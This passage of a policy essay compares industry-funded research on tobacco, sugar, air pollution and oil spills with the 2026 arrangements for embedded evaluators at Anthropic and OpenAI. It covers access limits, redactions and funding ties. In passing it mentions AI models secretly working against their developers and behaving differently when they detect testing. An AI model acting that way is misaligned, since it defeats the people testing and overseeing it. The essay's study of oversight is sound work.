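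In 2017 Philip Morris International pledged $80 million a year, close to $1 billion in all, to a new body called the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. The Foundation was a separate non-profit with its own board and claimed to be independent of the company. Its first president, Derek Yach, had been a senior official at the World Health Organization (WHO), so his credentials, like Little's, were real. The WHO refused to work with the Foundation and urged governments to do the same.

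In 2018 Yvette van der Eijk, Lisa Bero and Ruth Malone compared the Foundation's claims of independence with its legal documents and concluded that the documents did not support the claims. The Foundation's purpose also limited its freedom. It worked on harm reduction, which includes moving smokers to less dangerous products, and the company was building a business in e-cigarettes and heated tobacco. The board could choose any topic in that field and still be useful to the company. In its first year the Foundation spent more on public relations than on research, but this may partly reflect a slow start, since it had not yet spent most of its budget.

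The company also kept some control over the money. In 2020 it cut its pledge to $35 million a year, starting in 2022. In 2023 the two sides ended the agreement with a final payment of $140 million, and the next year the Foundation renamed itself Global Action to End Smoking. The WHO still objects because the money came from the company. After the final payment, the company could no longer threaten to withhold money, but its funding had already shaped the Foundation's staff and programme for six years.

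Some journals and charities now apply a general rule instead of judging each such arrangement separately. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, several health journals refuse papers with tobacco industry funding, and research charities such as Cancer Research UK have policies to keep the industry away from the work they fund. Even so, representatives of British American Tobacco or Philip Morris International attended 213 scientific events between 2012 and 2021 and showed posters at more than half of them.

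Refusing company money also has a drawback if nobody else pays for the research. Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri (2025), in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, report that poor-quality industry science dominates the literature on some of the newer nicotine products. They doubt that disclosure and peer review can fix this, because a good reviewer will approve sound research on a distracting question. They would prefer a tax on the industry, with the money going to a research fund that the companies don't run.

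### Public money and company plans

Companies can still choose the questions in publicly funded research if they help to plan the programme. From 1968, the Tobacco Working Group advised the US National Cancer Institute on developing a less hazardous cigarette. Its members included government and university scientists and senior scientists from the cigarette companies. There was a good reason to include the companies' scientists, because they knew how to make cigarettes and their employers could sell a safer design.

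The group's question suited those employers, because research on safer cigarettes assumes that people will keep smoking. In 1978 Gio Gori, who led the institute's programme, published calculations suggesting that people could smoke limited numbers of certain low-tar cigarettes with little detectable extra risk. Later research found that smokers of such brands often made up for the lower nicotine by inhaling more deeply or smoking more. Gori may have made an honest mistake, but it would have mattered less if the programme had also studied how to help people quit.

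The sugar industry had even more influence on a public programme it did not pay for. In 1966 the National Institute of Dental Research began planning a campaign to wipe out tooth decay within a decade. The following year its advisory council named three main areas of work: fluoride, making the bacteria that cause decay less harmful, and changing diets. Robert Stephan, a scientist at the institute, was already developing an animal test to show which foods cause decay, and foods containing sucrose would probably have ranked near the top.

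*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* traces what happened next using 319 documents from the papers of a chemist who had advised the industry's research foundation. As early as 1950 the foundation had written that its dental research aimed to control decay by methods other than eating less carbohydrate. In the late 1960s it helped to pay for work on a vaccine, although the institute's own test of one in hamsters had failed. In October 1969 the foundation's successor convened a panel on tooth decay that included eight of the nine members of the government's steering committee, and then sent the government a report on research priorities.

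When the National Caries Program invited applications in 1971, its call copied or paraphrased 78% of the industry's report. The call concentrated on fluoride, bacteria and food additives, and the programme launched without the research that most threatened sugar sales. The overlap is strong evidence that the industry and the institute agreed, but weaker evidence that the industry changed anyone's mind. The documents come from one archive, the people involved were not available for interviews, and the institute's scientists were already interested in bacteria. Whatever the cause, the programme adopted most of the industry's research priorities without industry funding.

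### Three bodies built to keep payers from choosing

Some organisations take money from an industry, or from a tax on its products, under rules designed to keep the payers from influencing which research is done. The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980, studies the health effects of air pollution. California's Tobacco-Related Disease Research Program began after voters approved a cigarette tax of 25 cents a pack in 1988. BP paid for the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative after its Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010.

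| | Health Effects Institute | California's programme | Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | US government and makers of vehicles and engines, about half each | Buyers and sellers of cigarettes, through the tax | BP: $500 million over ten years |
| Who picks the topics | A committee of outside scientists | The University of California, within limits set by law | A board of 20 scientists; BP named half and an alliance of Gulf states the other half |
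| Who reviews the work | Outside reviewers; a separate committee assesses the finished research | Scientists from outside California | Outside scientists |
| Who holds the data | The researchers, who must give others access | The researchers and their universities | The researchers, who must put them in a public database |
| Who may publish | The researchers; the institute also publishes its own report on each project | The researchers | The researchers, without BP's approval |
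| Can the payer stop? | Yes, either side can | The companies cannot, but legislators can redirect the money | Not easily, because a contract fixed the amount |

The Health Effects Institute has an advantage over the Council for Tobacco Research because its funders want different answers. A regulator may want evidence for stricter limits, while a car maker usually does not. Each side provides about half the budget, so neither can easily dominate, and the institute's reputation depends on both continuing to trust it.

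In the 1990s two large studies found that people in American cities with more fine particles in the air died earlier. The government used the studies to justify new limits in 1997. Critics demanded the raw data, but the Harvard scientists behind one of the studies had promised participants confidentiality. The Health Effects Institute arranged for an independent team to reanalyse the original data from both studies without making them public, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the results. Companies whose engines emit fine particles helped fund the institute, so they had helped to pay for evidence supporting rules they would have to obey.

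Critics can still point to decisions that suited the institute's industry funders. In 1999 one of its panels advised against using data on railway workers to calculate how much diesel exhaust raises the risk of lung cancer. The panel had scientific reasons, but its advice also made strict rules harder to justify. In 2015 another panel concluded that newer studies of truck drivers and miners could support such calculations, which a body controlled by engine makers would probably not have done.

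In California the cigarette companies have no part in choosing the research. In 2010 scientists funded by the programme reported that nicotine left on indoor surfaces can react with a common air pollutant to form nitrosamines, the family of chemicals that Philip Morris's funders had stopped looking for in 1991. The programme is more exposed to politicians, who diverted much of its money to other uses in the mid-1990s, and its income falls as people smoke less. An applicant might reasonably wonder whether a programme set up to fight tobacco would welcome a study favourable to e-cigarettes, so industrial selection could work in the other direction.

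BP offered scientists two kinds of deal after the same oil spill, and the terms made a large difference to their freedom to publish. In the summer of 2010, its lawyers tried to hire Gulf Coast scientists as consultants under contracts that restricted what they could publish. Scientists funded through the research initiative could publish what they found. In 2015, a group funded by the initiative reported that chemical dispersants, which BP had used in large amounts to break up the oil, could slow down the microbes that digest it. Scientists at ExxonMobil disputed the result, but BP had no power to stop its publication. The board is the weak point, because a funder that names half the members can choose people whose interests match its own without instructing them.

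Joanna Cohen and colleagues published a list of tests for such programmes in the journal *Tobacco Control* in 2009. They asked whether a programme:

- is transparent and independent of the payer;
- awards its money by competition;
- lets researchers own their data and publish freely;
- sets its own research agenda;
- has independent governance;
- protects against conflicts of interest;
- counteracts the publicity that the industry gains from paying;
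- is feasible.

Of these tests, the council's ordinary grants would most clearly have failed the one on publicity, since the Tobacco Institute advertised the spending. California's programme does best on this test because nobody gives a company credit for paying a tax, whereas BP could point to its $500 million. But publicity also makes a voluntary fund more feasible, since it is often why a company agrees to one.

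### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers now let some outsiders work inside their offices. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, explains why this could help. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before release, but the break-in at Hugging Face came from agents at a much earlier stage. Some of the most serious risks also depend on how a company uses and monitors its models internally, and a model may behave differently when it can tell that someone is testing it.

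In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". A Reuters report carried in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two unnamed people and said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. One of the two people thought that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

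On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. The table shows the main arrangements.

| Evaluator and host | Task | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
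| METR at Anthropic | Six staff assess risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of a chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff spend four months on whether models secretly work against their developers | Restricted contact with employees; OpenAI can request redactions |
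| METR at OpenAI | Search for misbehaviour in one very large training run, and a test of monitoring | OpenAI and METR agree the run and the access in advance |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six-week review of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Covers only those tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's terms with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo Research are better than those the cigarette companies gave anyone. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted text. Apollo Research will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not ask for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly what it could not examine as essential to the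 agreement. With a similar right, an outsider could have added a note about the missing smokers to Philip Morris's 1991 conference poster.

The rules on talking to staff are weaker. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Suppose an OpenAI researcher told Apollo that a manager had stopped a worrying study. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo had no independent evidence, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement, and readers would not know what it was about.

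Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop. Korbak may bear a grudge, but the published terms support him on access. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

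The tobacco companies routed laboratory reports through lawyers so that they could claim privilege over them. Anthropic's exclusion of legally privileged information looks routine, and most companies would insist on it, but it leaves room for the same tactic. Developers will involve lawyers more often as lawsuits increase. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents. An evaluator could reduce the risk by asking for a list of the withheld documents with their dates and general subjects, as American courts commonly require.

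Evaluators also need to be independent of the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that they should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it. But Anthropic pays one of its own evaluators, Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, and admitted that no settled system exists for funding it. Anthropic itself thinks that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

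Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since December 2025, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, which also reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may be freer to criticise Anthropic than a small firm. But a manager at Accenture could still worry that a harsh report would lead Anthropic to leave the joint group.

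### What secrecy can and cannot justify

A clear test of outside access came in November 2026, with METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review had started under an arrangement that predated the embedded evaluators. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before.

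ETV Bharat also prints a defence by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought publishing what drives the speed-up would help competitors and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risk METR was studying. This is a better reason for secrecy than the cigarette companies had. A detailed account of how to speed up AI research, or of how a model helped with a biological weapon, might do harm, while a published study of tar on mouse skin could not have made cigarettes more dangerous.

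The company decides what to redact, and evidence that is dangerous to publish can also embarrass the company. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report differ. The public version gave the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

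The public version contained nothing false and did not hide a disaster, but someone who read only that version would have been more reassured than someone who read both. No outsider without METR's access could have noticed the difference. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish both findings.

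The air pollution studies suggest another way to handle confidential evidence. A body that both sides trusted arranged for other scientists to check people's medical records, so the original scientists did not have to release them. But Harvard had promised the participants confidentiality, whereas an AI developer mostly protects its own information. A fairer arrangement would let someone other than the developer decide disputed redactions. It would also set a date on which redactions expire, since information that would help a rival this year may be harmless three years later.

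### Who could pay, and who could grant access

Government institutes solve part of the problem. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test advanced models with public money, so a developer cannot cut their budgets. But developers mostly give them access voluntarily and could narrow it. Ministers can also change what the institutes study. When Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, the government announced that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech, though people have accused AI systems of doing harm in both areas.

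A register of approved auditors could set minimum standards for skill and independence. In the United States, accounting firms that audit listed companies must register with a public oversight board, which inspects their work and can punish them. But the audited company still pays the firm, and the firm may hope to keep the client.

In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a way to make pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat more independent of the factories they audited. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some readings checked again. Those auditors were about 80% less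 likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

The result is good evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from the company. It may not carry over fully to AI, because an inspector can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, while two competent evaluators can look at the same model and disagree in good faith about its dangers. Few organisations can do the work, and one that had tested a developer's models for years would know things that a randomly chosen newcomer would not. A regulator could keep a short list of qualified evaluators and assign from it.

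Pooling the companies' money is a limited safeguard because they may all want the same answer, as the cigarette companies did when they pooled theirs. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, with several philanthropists, set up an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million through the companies' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. An outside organisation ran the fund at first, but the Forum took over in 2025 after that organisation closed. The fund's grants may well be good, but it would do poorly on Cohen and colleagues' tests of independence and publicity because the companies' own association runs it and their contributions are voluntary.

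A legislature that requires developers to use a share of their computing power for safety research could instead send part of that share to a fund that neither the companies nor their association controls. Suppose a developer with 100,000 chips had to use 20% of its computing time on safety and give a quarter of that to the fund. Independent researchers would have the use of 5,000 chips, and the developer would still control the other 15,000 used for safety. The fund would also need money for research that uses little computing power, such as studies of chatbot users.

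The fund's researchers would still have to ask the developer for its incident reports and usage logs. For social media, the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for data from the largest platforms. If the regulator approves the request, the platform has to provide access, though it can ask for changes to protect trade secrets or security, and the regulator decides whether to accept them. A similar rule for AI would probably also have to give the regulator the unredacted evidence, since it could not otherwise judge a company's claim of secrecy.
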